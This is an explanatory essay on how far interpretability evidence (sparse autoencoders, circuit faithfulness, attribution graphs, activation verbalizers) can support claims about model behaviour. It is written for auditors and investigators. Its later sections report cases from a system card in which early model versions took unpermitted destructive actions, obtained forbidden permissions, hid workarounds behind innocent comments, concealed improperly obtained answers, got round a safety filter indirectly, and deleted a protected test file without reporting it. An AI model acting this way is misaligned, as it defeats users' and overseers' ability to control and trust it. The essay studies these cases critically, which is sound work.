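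An investigator needs to know which route produced the original answer. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a patch of this kind changes the answer through a route the model wasn't using before. The patch can still be useful for controlling the model.

### One network, many explanations

Sometimes several explanations fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, p and q, is 1. A network could produce these same outputs through different steps. It could work out "p or q" and "p and q", and give 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could work out "p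 without q" and "q without p", and give 1 if either is true.

The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way that fitted the activations. This produced an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. A match was perfect if swapping activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, so causal interventions with perfect scores supported two different accounts of the same small network.

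The totals may overstate the conflict in practice. Two explanations count as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and only place a step in different neurons, a difference a regulator might not care about. The researchers also never required one explanation to pass both searches, so they didn't measure how far combining tests would narrow the list. They suggest that an explanation deserves more trust if it meets many criteria, so there may still be a case for combining evidence.

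The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but it stopped falling at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and the researchers couldn't search the earlier layers. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but say that somebody would have to show why.

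Research teams have also explained the same behaviour differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), studied small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as by finding the result of two successive rearrangements of five objects. They concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), studied the same task and concluded that the networks sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets and use these to find the answer.

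Both teams had several kinds of evidence, but Wilson Wu and colleagues later found structure that both had missed and combined parts of the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. An explanation that leaves out too much gives a weak guarantee or none, so this test is harder to pass by accident than matching a few measurements. Their explanation gave strong guarantees for many of their networks, but not all.

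### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Which features an SAE learns depends on how many its designers allow it to have. For *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features each. They then added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. A feature that made the rebuilt activations more accurate carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made them less accurate repeated information it already represented.

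About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, according to Lin and Liu's summary of these experiments. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues classified a feature as new if its direction was not similar enough to any in the smaller SAE. The share therefore depends partly on the similarity cutoff, which they chose after exploring the data.

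Larger SAEs can combine features as well as divide broad ones into finer ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards the SAE for using few active features, so it may learn "blue square" even if the model treats colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues found features like this in practice. They could break down one for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

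In the hospital case, an SAE of one size might have a single feature for "the user is a clinician", while an SAE of another size has separate features for doctors, nurses and medical vocabulary. Turning off the clinician feature in the first could give a different result from turning off the doctor feature in the second. SAEs of the same size can also disagree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs learned different features when only the random starting values had changed.

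Two experiments that use the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) might agree because both include its reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is 10 and the SAE rebuilds it as 8. An engineer turns off a feature that contributes 3 and puts the result, 5, into the model. The activation has fallen by 5, but only 3 of that came from the feature. The other 2 is reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding that 2 back, which gives 7, so that the activation falls only by the feature's contribution.

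### Good scores for random networks

Researchers usually can't read thousands of features, so they have a language model write a description of each one. They then test how well the description predicts which texts activate the feature. Heap and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), applied such tests to SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the average scores were similar to those for trained transformers in several settings.

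Descriptions of features from a random network can score well because even a random network turns different words into different activations. A feature might respond reliably to one word, and a correct description of it would then score well even though the network has learned nothing about the word. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that features from a trained network represent something the network learned, though this doesn't show that those features are meaningless.

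An auditor can guard against this by asking for the same score on a random version of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a different explanation, that the SAE's training contributes little, by comparing trained SAEs with ones that have random components. A developer who reports only one of these comparisons leaves the other explanation open.

### Faithfulness and the choice of ablation

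Faithfulness scores have a similar weakness, because they depend on what researchers put in place of the components outside the circuit. Suppose a model scores 4 on a task, with 3 coming from the circuit and 1 from a component outside it that contributes the same amount on every prompt in the task. If researchers set that component to zero, the score falls to 3 and faithfulness is 75%. If they set it to its average over the task's prompts, the score stays at 4 and faithfulness is 100%. If they use its activation from a different type of prompt, where it contributes −1, the score falls to 2 and faithfulness is 50%.

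These numbers are all correct because each ablation tests something different about the circuit. Setting a component to its average keeps whatever stays the same across the prompts, so the circuit only has to account for what varies. Setting it to zero removes the constant part too, so the circuit has to work without it.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that published circuits' scores could change greatly with apparently minor choices in how researchers ablate a model, such as whether they ablate whole components or only the connections between them. It concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. An auditor therefore can't compare an 87% score from one developer with a 95% score from another unless both used the same ablation on comparable prompts. High scores for one circuit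 under several ablations chosen in advance are better evidence than a single high score.

### When methods are independent

Two methods can use different mathematics and still depend on the same earlier decision. Researchers often choose a set of prompts, find a promising component or direction, and then apply every test to it. If the prompts never separate two possible causes, all the results will fit both. In the three-value network, A and C are equal on every input. In the hospital case, every clinician in the test conversations might use technical language, so the "clinician feature" could be responding to the language rather than to clinicians. A probe, a patch and a reconstruction based on those conversations would probably all fail to distinguish the two.

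Choosing a site can cause the same problem. Tests of the direction (1, 1, 0) examine only A and B, not C. Testing units of different sizes offers some protection. In GPT-2, patching one direction and patching the whole block gave conflicting results, which showed that something was wrong. Investigators should therefore report disagreements between methods. If a developer runs five tests and submits only the three that agree, the regulator doesn't see the most useful evidence.

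The same analyst also often applies the different methods. Someone who expects a feature to represent clinicians may choose examples, labels and control prompts that suit that interpretation. A second analyst who doesn't know the proposed explanation can provide a more independent check than the first analyst using a third technique.

The evidence for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is an example of better agreement. DAS found the direction by training on the model's outputs. Makelov and colleagues also calculated which direction would most change the attention of the name mover heads, without training anything on the outputs. The similarity between the two directions was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. They also confirmed that the earlier heads expected to supply the information do write to the direction DAS found. An error in training DAS would be unlikely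 to produce all of these results. They also examined how both directions behave on ordinary web text. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because much of it relied on an earlier account of which heads matter.

This success doesn't show how the information reaches the residual stream. Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified two heads in layer 8 that help to supply it. When Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested heads together and left out one at a time, leaving out either of these two weakened the effect most, which supports the earlier finding. But patching a direction in either head alone never produced the intended answer, and patching both produced it less than 20% of the time. Wu and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across many heads. The methods agreed about which heads matter most but not about how much of the mechanism those heads account for.

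For a claim about a feature's role in a mechanism, Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. They rate the evidence as stronger if it also includes tests of alternative pathways and controls for reconstruction error. An additional method is most useful if a rival explanation predicts that it will give a different result.

### What a reconstruction adds

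Because a hand-built reconstruction spells out every step, an investigator can work out what it predicts when someone changes one of them.

Matching outputs is a much weaker test. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas that compute XOR within the depth limit they set for one search. All 56 give the same outputs for the four possible input combinations, so even a perfect match can't show which formula the network uses.

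Changing an intermediate step can distinguish between some of the rival explanations. When p and q are both 1, an algorithm that computes "p or q" and "p and q" gives 0, because both are true. If an investigator changes "p and q" to false, the answer becomes 1. In the algorithm that computes "p without q" and "q without p", both steps are already false, so setting either to false changes nothing. To run this test on a network, the investigator must first decide which activations correspond to each step. The 159 perfect matches arose at this stage, so even this stronger test may leave more than one explanation.

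As with the curve detectors, a regulator should ask for a comparison of how the model and the reconstruction work internally. It should also ask for tests using inputs and changes to individual steps that the researchers did not use when writing the reconstruction.

### Networks with known mechanisms

To find out how often a method is wrong, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers who write the program know which components carry out each step, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds them. However, Tracr's networks have unusually many zero weights and lack much of the overlap between concepts that makes trained models difficult to interpret.

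*InterpBench* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is meant to make such tests more realistic. Its networks learn by ordinary training methods, with the added requirement that swapping particular activations changes the output as a chosen program predicts. Training also discourages components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. The resulting weights look more like those of normal networks. But the mechanism is less certain than in Tracr, because training used interventions to instil it, and the XOR experiments show that more than one algorithm can pass a test based on interventions.

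Artificial data can provide the same kind of check for SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers generated data from 128 known features. One type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. The researchers knew which setting was right only because they had made the data. An auditor who tried both settings on a real model would get two different sets of features, with no known features to compare them against.

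*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods on the same models and tasks. One part tests how well they find circuits, and the other tests how well they find a particular variable, such as the position of a name. In the results published with the benchmark, the best methods for finding circuits were those that estimate each connection's contribution or learn which connections to keep. DAS did best at finding variables, while SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

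These results make it harder for developers to choose whichever test favours their own method. But most of MIB's models are ordinary language models whose true mechanisms nobody knows. For those models, the benchmark scores a proposed variable by whether patching it changes the output as predicted, and the direction (1, 1, 0) would get a perfect score.

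## Whether the evidence holds for production models

Nobody has a correct account of how a production model works to check explanations against, and such a model is too large to rebuild by hand. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have therefore trained a readable substitute for much of a model and used it to trace individual answers.

### A trained stand-in

An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder takes the input to a block of neurons and predicts the block's output, so it can stand in for the block using a few active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block.

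The researchers first replaced every block of neurons in a small 18-layer research model with the transcoder. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because they left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. Even so, an investigator couldn't use the altered model in place of the real one.

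To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the substitute model in two ways. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and they copy the real model's attention patterns instead of letting the substitute compute its own. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation. A match with a hand-built reconstruction is informative because the reconstruction could have given a different output.

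The researchers use the corrected substitute to draw an attribution graph, which maps how the features active on one prompt contributed to one another and to the output. The strength of each connection is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features. If two features contribute 4 and 2 to a third, and error nodes contribute another 4, then features account for only 6 of the total 10, or 60%.

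A full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers keep only the parts that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by the share of input to its important nodes that comes from features in the graph. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered this score from 0.87 to 0.70. A person then sorts the remaining features into groups and names them.

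### Testing a graph on the real model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It could do this by recalling a memorised answer or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained both a direct route and one that passed through features for Texas.

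Since a graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested it by changing features in the real one. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital mostly unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento, which a memorised answer about Dallas wouldn't explain. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

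Some of these tests could not have failed, because the researchers hold altered features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, and up to that layer the direct effects automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The choice of layer can also make the results look stronger, because Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often set a feature to the negative of its normal value. Features are never negative in ordinary use, so this puts the model in a state that no text would produce.

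Some predictions were only partly right. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel routes, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that this route affects the last digit, but it didn't fully show how the route works.

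Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by ablating the first feature in a pair and measuring the effect on the second. The rank correlation between these effects and the strength of the links in the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs put every effect in the right order. The substitute predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew with each further layer.

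### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This rough estimate matters to investigators because they have to explain the prompt that caused the harm and can't choose an easier one.

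A model's responses to unusual prompts can be especially difficult to explain. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why a model had refused a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder probably performs badly on such text because it is very different from typical prompts. An auditor checking safeguards would want explanations for this kind of text.

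Copying the attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't explain them. In one example, the model was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had used attention to identify that option.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In the hospital case, the assistant may have omitted its warning because something suppressed a feature that normally produces one. An investigator would have to suspect this and add the inactive feature to the graph, perhaps after comparing the conversation with a similar one in which the assistant did give a warning.

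Since 2025, attribution graphs have become one tool among several. Outsiders can produce them for popular open-weight models with the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Zhong and colleagues found that circuit tracing gave their auditing agent no reliable advantage, though they tested it on small models with planted rules. In 2026, Anthropic still used the graphs to check the results of a newer method, which describes activations in words and is prominent in Anthropic's most detailed study of a recent model.

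### The tools used on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a long study of the model's internals. The company gave selected partners access to the model for defensive cybersecurity instead of releasing it to the public. Its staff had already used early versions for real work and observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with versions before the final one.

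The researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They also used directions with meanings chosen in advance. To find an emotion vector, they compared the model's activations on stories whose characters felt different emotions. Persona vectors came from a similar comparison of text written by models prompted to adopt different personalities.

The newest tool was the activation verbalizer, a language model that receives an activation and describes it in words. To train one, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first becomes the verbalizer. The second, the reconstructor, is given only the verbalizer's text and is trained to rebuild the original activation from it. Training rewards both copies when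 the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The match is scored on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may invent details. If a concept appears consistently in the verbalizer's text, especially at several tokens, the company considers this solid evidence that the model's activations represent it.

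### Replaying a transcript up to the destructive act

Anthropic's researchers collected transcripts of real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without proper permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. They cut each transcript just before the act and had the model continue from there repeatedly, so they could measure how often it repeated the act. If it does so in 30 of 100 continuations, for example, researchers can test whether an intervention changes that rate. But every transcript had already led to a destructive act once, so the rate doesn't measure how often the model behaves this way in ordinary use.

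The researchers then steered the model with many emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features. Steering it towards positive emotions, such as peaceful or relaxed, made it deliberate less before acting and take destructive actions more often. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia, or towards a cautious, analytical or perfectionist persona, had the opposite effect. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions lead the model to act immediately, while negative ones lead it to deliberate first. It had not expected this result, so the explanation needs to be tested separately.

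The researchers then looked at activations in unsteered sessions. Before destructive actions, vectors for positive emotions were more active on average, and vectors for negative emotions and careful personas were less active. This matched the steering results, so for these directions the study has both kinds of experiment Craver asks for, one that changes the part and one that observes it while the whole does its task.

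The second experiment, however, did not separate harm from lack of deliberation. The destructive turns led straight to a harmful action, while the comparison turns came before the model stopped to think. The activations might therefore mark turns in which the model is about to act without deliberating, whether or not the action is harmful. Including turns that led straight to a harmless action would have distinguished the two explanations.

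Anthropic describes no random-direction control for the steering experiment. The results partly make up for this, because positive emotions raised the rate of destructive actions and negative emotions lowered it, which general damage from steering wouldn't easily explain. The researchers also measured each effect as the difference between steering along a vector and steering against it, which cancels out any damage that both cause.

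### A feature that suppressed misconduct in both directions

Measuring only the difference between the results of pushing in opposite directions can hide an effect. If the model normally misbehaves in 40% of continuations and pushing in either direction reduces this to 10%, the difference is zero even though both pushes had a large effect.

Something similar happened in one of Anthropic's experiments. During a coding session, the model lacked credentials it needed, so it searched for some in places it should not have looked. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. Weakening this feature made the search less likely, because the model did the task by ordinary means without considering a search. Amplifying it also made the search less likely, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased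 misconduct, while stronger amplification led to refusal.

Anthropic believes that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it, so that a small increase in its activity promotes the action while a large one triggers refusal. Anthropic also notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But those three had a similarity of only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so most of the support comes from the steering results.

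If a developer wanted to use this feature as a safeguard, a regulator would need tests at several strengths and in several settings. The feature would also be an unreliable alarm, because it might be highly active before a refusal.

### Tracing misconduct back to training

The researchers had less success in explaining how training had affected such behaviour. They cut off transcripts of various kinds of misconduct partway through and compared how the model continued them before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions increased most, while concealment and destructive actions fell modestly. The misconduct rate measured before post-training may be too high, because the text before the cut can already contain subtle misconduct for the model to continue.

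Anthropic couldn't trace these changes to particular representations. The effect of steering with an individual feature often changed during post-training, and the features with strong effects weren't clearly those whose activity had changed. In some cases a simple search of the training data for key phrases worked better, because it found examples in which very similar behaviour had been rewarded.

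This also limits what a regulator can conclude about the final model from the steering experiments. The researchers ran them on earlier versions, partly because destructive behaviour was more common in those versions. If the effects of features change during training, they may also differ between the earlier versions and the one that partners received.

### Whether the model recognised a test

To find out whether the model had recognised tests without mentioning it, Anthropic ran the verbalizer on the token just before each of the model's replies in automated audits. It first removed audits in which the text mentioned testing. 83.0% of turns showed no sign that the model recognised a test, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed signs of recognition. In most of these 7.6%, the model didn't mention it.

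These figures count turns, and counting larger units gives a different impression. Unspoken recognition appeared in 28.7% of conversations and in a majority of investigations, which could each include several conversations, though some of those investigations ended with an open discussion of testing.

For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions and found signs of test recognition in only seven, so the verbalizer doesn't detect tests everywhere. But coding sessions differ from audits about shutdown or dangerous requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms might be more common in high-stakes real conversations.

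A second tool, a probe, gave less reassuring results. The researchers built it by comparing activations on prompts that described a situation as a test with activations on prompts that described the same situation without calling it a test. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both tools flagged and presented four of them in detail.

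Two unrelated tools will sometimes agree by chance. If one flags 7% of turns and the other flags 5%, they will both flag about 3.5 turns in every 1,000. To show that the agreement is meaningful, Anthropic would have to report how much more often the tools agreed than this chance rate.

The researchers also tested whether recognising a test affects behaviour. They subtracted directions for test awareness, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, they subtracted directions made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Subtracting the three test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Effects on deception were small, and those on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The control directions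 had weaker effects or none distinguishable from chance.

This is some of the study's best causal evidence, because the control had a similar sentence structure and the researchers measured what the model did. The directions may still mix recognition of tests with general caution. The control sentences about trains can't rule that out, but a control made from prompts about caution in ordinary work could.

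### What the evidence on cover-ups supports

The system card's summary describes three rare episodes in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then appeared to hide it. Anthropic writes that features linked to concealment and avoiding suspicion show that these versions were "aware their actions were deceptive", even where this was unclear from what the model wrote.

Its detailed analysis of cover-ups examines two transcripts. In one, the model gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have, edited some files, and set up its workaround to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave an innocent reason, to keep later file comparisons clean. During the clean-up, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active, and the verbalizer described the action as "cleanup to avoid detection".

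In the other transcript, the model accidentally saw the answer to a problem in records it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the stated margin of error so the result wouldn't look suspicious. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, and the verbalizer's text described a wish not to appear to know the answer.

Anthropic reports no intervention on either transcript. Its study of destructive and overeager actions included steering experiments, but they tested other behaviour. A reader of the summary might assume that they also tested the cover-ups.

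The first case depends more on internal evidence than the second. In the second, the model had written that its margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so the transcript alone is good evidence that it was hiding something. In the first, the model's stated reason was plausible, so the argument for deception relies much more on feature labels and the verbalizer, and the transcript offers less independent support for what they show.

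What appears to be the third episode fits the summary less well. A safety filter blocked part of the model's plan, and the model agreed that the block was right but then tried to get the same result indirectly. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy were active. In the detailed section, however, Anthropic concludes from the verbalizer's text that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. It explains that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. The same caution should apply to the other two episodes, where similar features support the claim of awareness.

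Anthropic also interprets the absence of features in different ways. When the model ran the search that accidentally revealed the answer, no worrying features were active, and the company took this as a sign of a real accident. Elsewhere in the study, it found no SAE feature for awareness of being graded, and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned one. The absence is stronger evidence in the first case, because the SAE did have features for cheating, which became active later in the same transcript. But the SAE reads only one layer, so it can't rule out an intention represented elsewhere in the model.

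Researchers could test the cover-ups with the method they used for destructive actions. They could cut off the first transcript before the clean-up, weaken the concealment features, and count how often the model disclosed what it had done. As controls, they could apply equally strong pushes in other directions. They could also examine a session in which the user had asked for the same clean-up. If the same features and descriptions appeared there, they would be poor evidence of deceptive intent.

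Anthropic describes two episodes from training. In one, the model used a forbidden method and left a marker in its work claiming that it hadn't. In the other, it deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and didn't mention this in its report. In both cases, the verbalizer's text referred to a grader, although the model never wrote about one. Anthropic says it did not test whether this hidden awareness affected the model's output.

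In the second episode, the verbalizer referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, and Anthropic was inclined to trust the signal because it was so persistent. However, the instructions had told the model that most of its reward would come from making certain tests pass. All the later activations could carry that information, so the mentions aren't independent. They may show only that the model retained its instructions, not that it deleted the file to satisfy a grader.

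### Whether a verbalizer's text is true

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the verbalizer's training tests whether the reconstructor can identify the activation from the text, not whether the text describes the activation correctly. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "a storm at sea" when the model represented anger, and the reconstructor learned the connection. The rebuilt activation would be accurate, but the text would mislead an investigator.

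Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the basic training goal makes the verbalizer's text meaningful to people. To keep it readable, they first train the verbalizer on summaries of ordinary text and then discourage it from straying too far from that style. They also report that the verbalizer makes false claims about the input. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can establish this only for claims they can check against the input, which excludes claims about what the model secretly believes.

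*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims increased as reconstruction improved. It attributes this to the reward, which favours any text that helps to recover the activation, whether or not the input supports it. For example, an invented king may help the reconstructor identify the right dynasty. A reconstruction score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the statements are true, and a higher score may come with more false ones.

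The same work proposes a more useful check. A separate language model uses an explanation to make predictions about the input it came from. Researchers then repeat this with an explanation taken from a different input. If the predictions are just as accurate, the original explanation added no information specific to that input.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, address the same problem by splitting the task in two. Their system first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. An auditor can compare the reconstruction with the real prompt to find errors. This helps with facts that were in the prompt, but less with a belief that the model formed without stating it.

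The verbalizer is a capable language model, so its explanations may also draw on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates whether such explanations represent information in the model under study. In a cover-up case, the activations may encode that the model is deleting traces of its work, while the verbalizer may supply a motive that any experienced reader of the transcript could guess.

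Some causal evidence supports the verbalizer's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 completing a rhyme that normally ended in "rabbit". The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had planned this word before starting the line. The researchers edited the text to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Investigators could apply this test to the first cover-up by changing "to avoid detection" to the innocent reason the model had given and checking whether the model then disclosed the workaround.

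Evidence on test awareness is less direct because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer reported test awareness more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when they made an evaluation more realistic. This pattern would be expected if the reports were accurate, but also if the activations only encoded that the text looked artificial and the model had not concluded that it was in a test.

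Verbalizers can still provide good leads. In an auditing game with a planted objective, agents with a verbalizer found the cause of a model's misbehaviour more often than agents with the comparison tools, even without access to the model's training data. However, on the natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied, a verbalizer didn't help an agent predict which changes to a prompt would matter.

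### Whether a feature's label is right

Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a feature label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected texts that activate the feature. Support is moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on new examples, including ones where the feature should stay inactive. Stronger support comes from testing the label on deliberately difficult examples and from showing that it doesn't fit similar features equally well.

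Anthropic shows the texts that most activate individual features and the tokens those features make more likely. In its large-scale monitoring of training, it also chose features by comparing pairs of prompts with and without a particular concept, which is a better test. But some of these features were active when the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, and the monitoring system had to filter out those cases. A "deception" feature may be active when the subject is deception, as well as when the model is deceiving someone.

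The monitoring system flagged a transcript when a feature's highest activation fell in the top 1% of a comparison set, so it would flag about one in a hundred similar transcripts even if nothing were wrong. In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, which solved the task, while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The system had selected this transcript because of that feature, so the feature's activity can't also confirm that the model regarded its action as wrong. An independent test would use transcripts chosen for another reason.

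Researchers can mislabel even simple features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could check the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Nobody can list every form of guilt or deception, so mistakes in labeling features for those concepts are much harder to find.

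### When the model changes

A developer would have to repeat much of this work for each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form available for general use, has extra safeguards for high-risk subjects. The April experiments can't establish how this newer model works, especially since the effects of individual features had already changed between versions of Mythos Preview. A regulator would need new steering results for the shared model and behavioural tests of each form with its own safeguards in place.

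## Whether internal evidence can explain a single incident

An incident investigator has to explain one thing the model did and needs evidence about the version that was running at the time, while a regulator needs evidence about the model that people use now. In the hospital case, a feature that usually causes missing warnings may not have caused the one under investigation.

Researchers can measure a tendency by counting how often a behavior occurs across many runs. To explain a single incident, they need to compare it with a run that never took place. This comparison is harder because models sample each token partly at random, so the same conversation can end with a warning in one run and without one in the next.

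### From rates to one event

Suppose an AI agent deleted a customer's files. The investigator cuts the transcript just before the deletion, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and has the model continue from there 100 times. It deletes the files in 40 runs. The investigator then suppresses one direction in the model's activations and repeats the 100 runs, and the model deletes the files in 10 of them.

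These rates put bounds on the probability that the direction was necessary for a deletion that did occur, but they don't determine it. Suppose the investigator used the same 100 random seeds (the numbers from which a program generates its random choices) for both sets of runs, so that each run without suppression has a partner with it. The counts of 40 deletions without suppression and 10 with it are consistent with different effects. If the 10 remaining deletions all come from seeds that also led to a deletion without suppression, then suppression prevented 30 of the original 40, or 75%. But if they all come from seeds that were harmless before, it prevented all 40 and caused 10 new ones.

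The probability that the direction was necessary therefore lies between 0.75 and 1. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the general limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). If p is the rate of harm with the direction left alone and q is the rate with it suppressed, the lower limit is

(p − q) / p = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75.

The upper limit is the smaller of (1 − q) / p and 1. Here (1 − 0.10) / 0.40 is 2.25, so the upper limit is 1.

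The formula requires the direction's presence to be unconfounded, meaning that nothing else that affects deletions differs between the two groups. Continuing the same transcript with and without suppressing the direction meets this condition. Comparing ordinary sessions in which the direction happened to be strong or weak might not, because a difficult task could both strengthen the direction and make deletions more likely.

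The figure of 0.75 is also an estimate, and with 100 runs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit runs from about 0.53 to 0.87. The rates also depend on where the investigator cuts the transcript. A model that has already written most of the command will probably finish it whatever the investigator suppresses.

Even a probability of 1 would show only that this deletion would not have happened with the investigator's edit in place, not what the direction represents. The developer may have labelled the direction "disregard for the user", but it could instead track how close the model is to finishing its task. The edit could also make the model worse at writing commands. Any of these explanations would account for the drop from 40 deletions to 10. To tell them apart, the investigator needs matched controls and sessions in which the user had asked for the deletion.

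### Replaying the run

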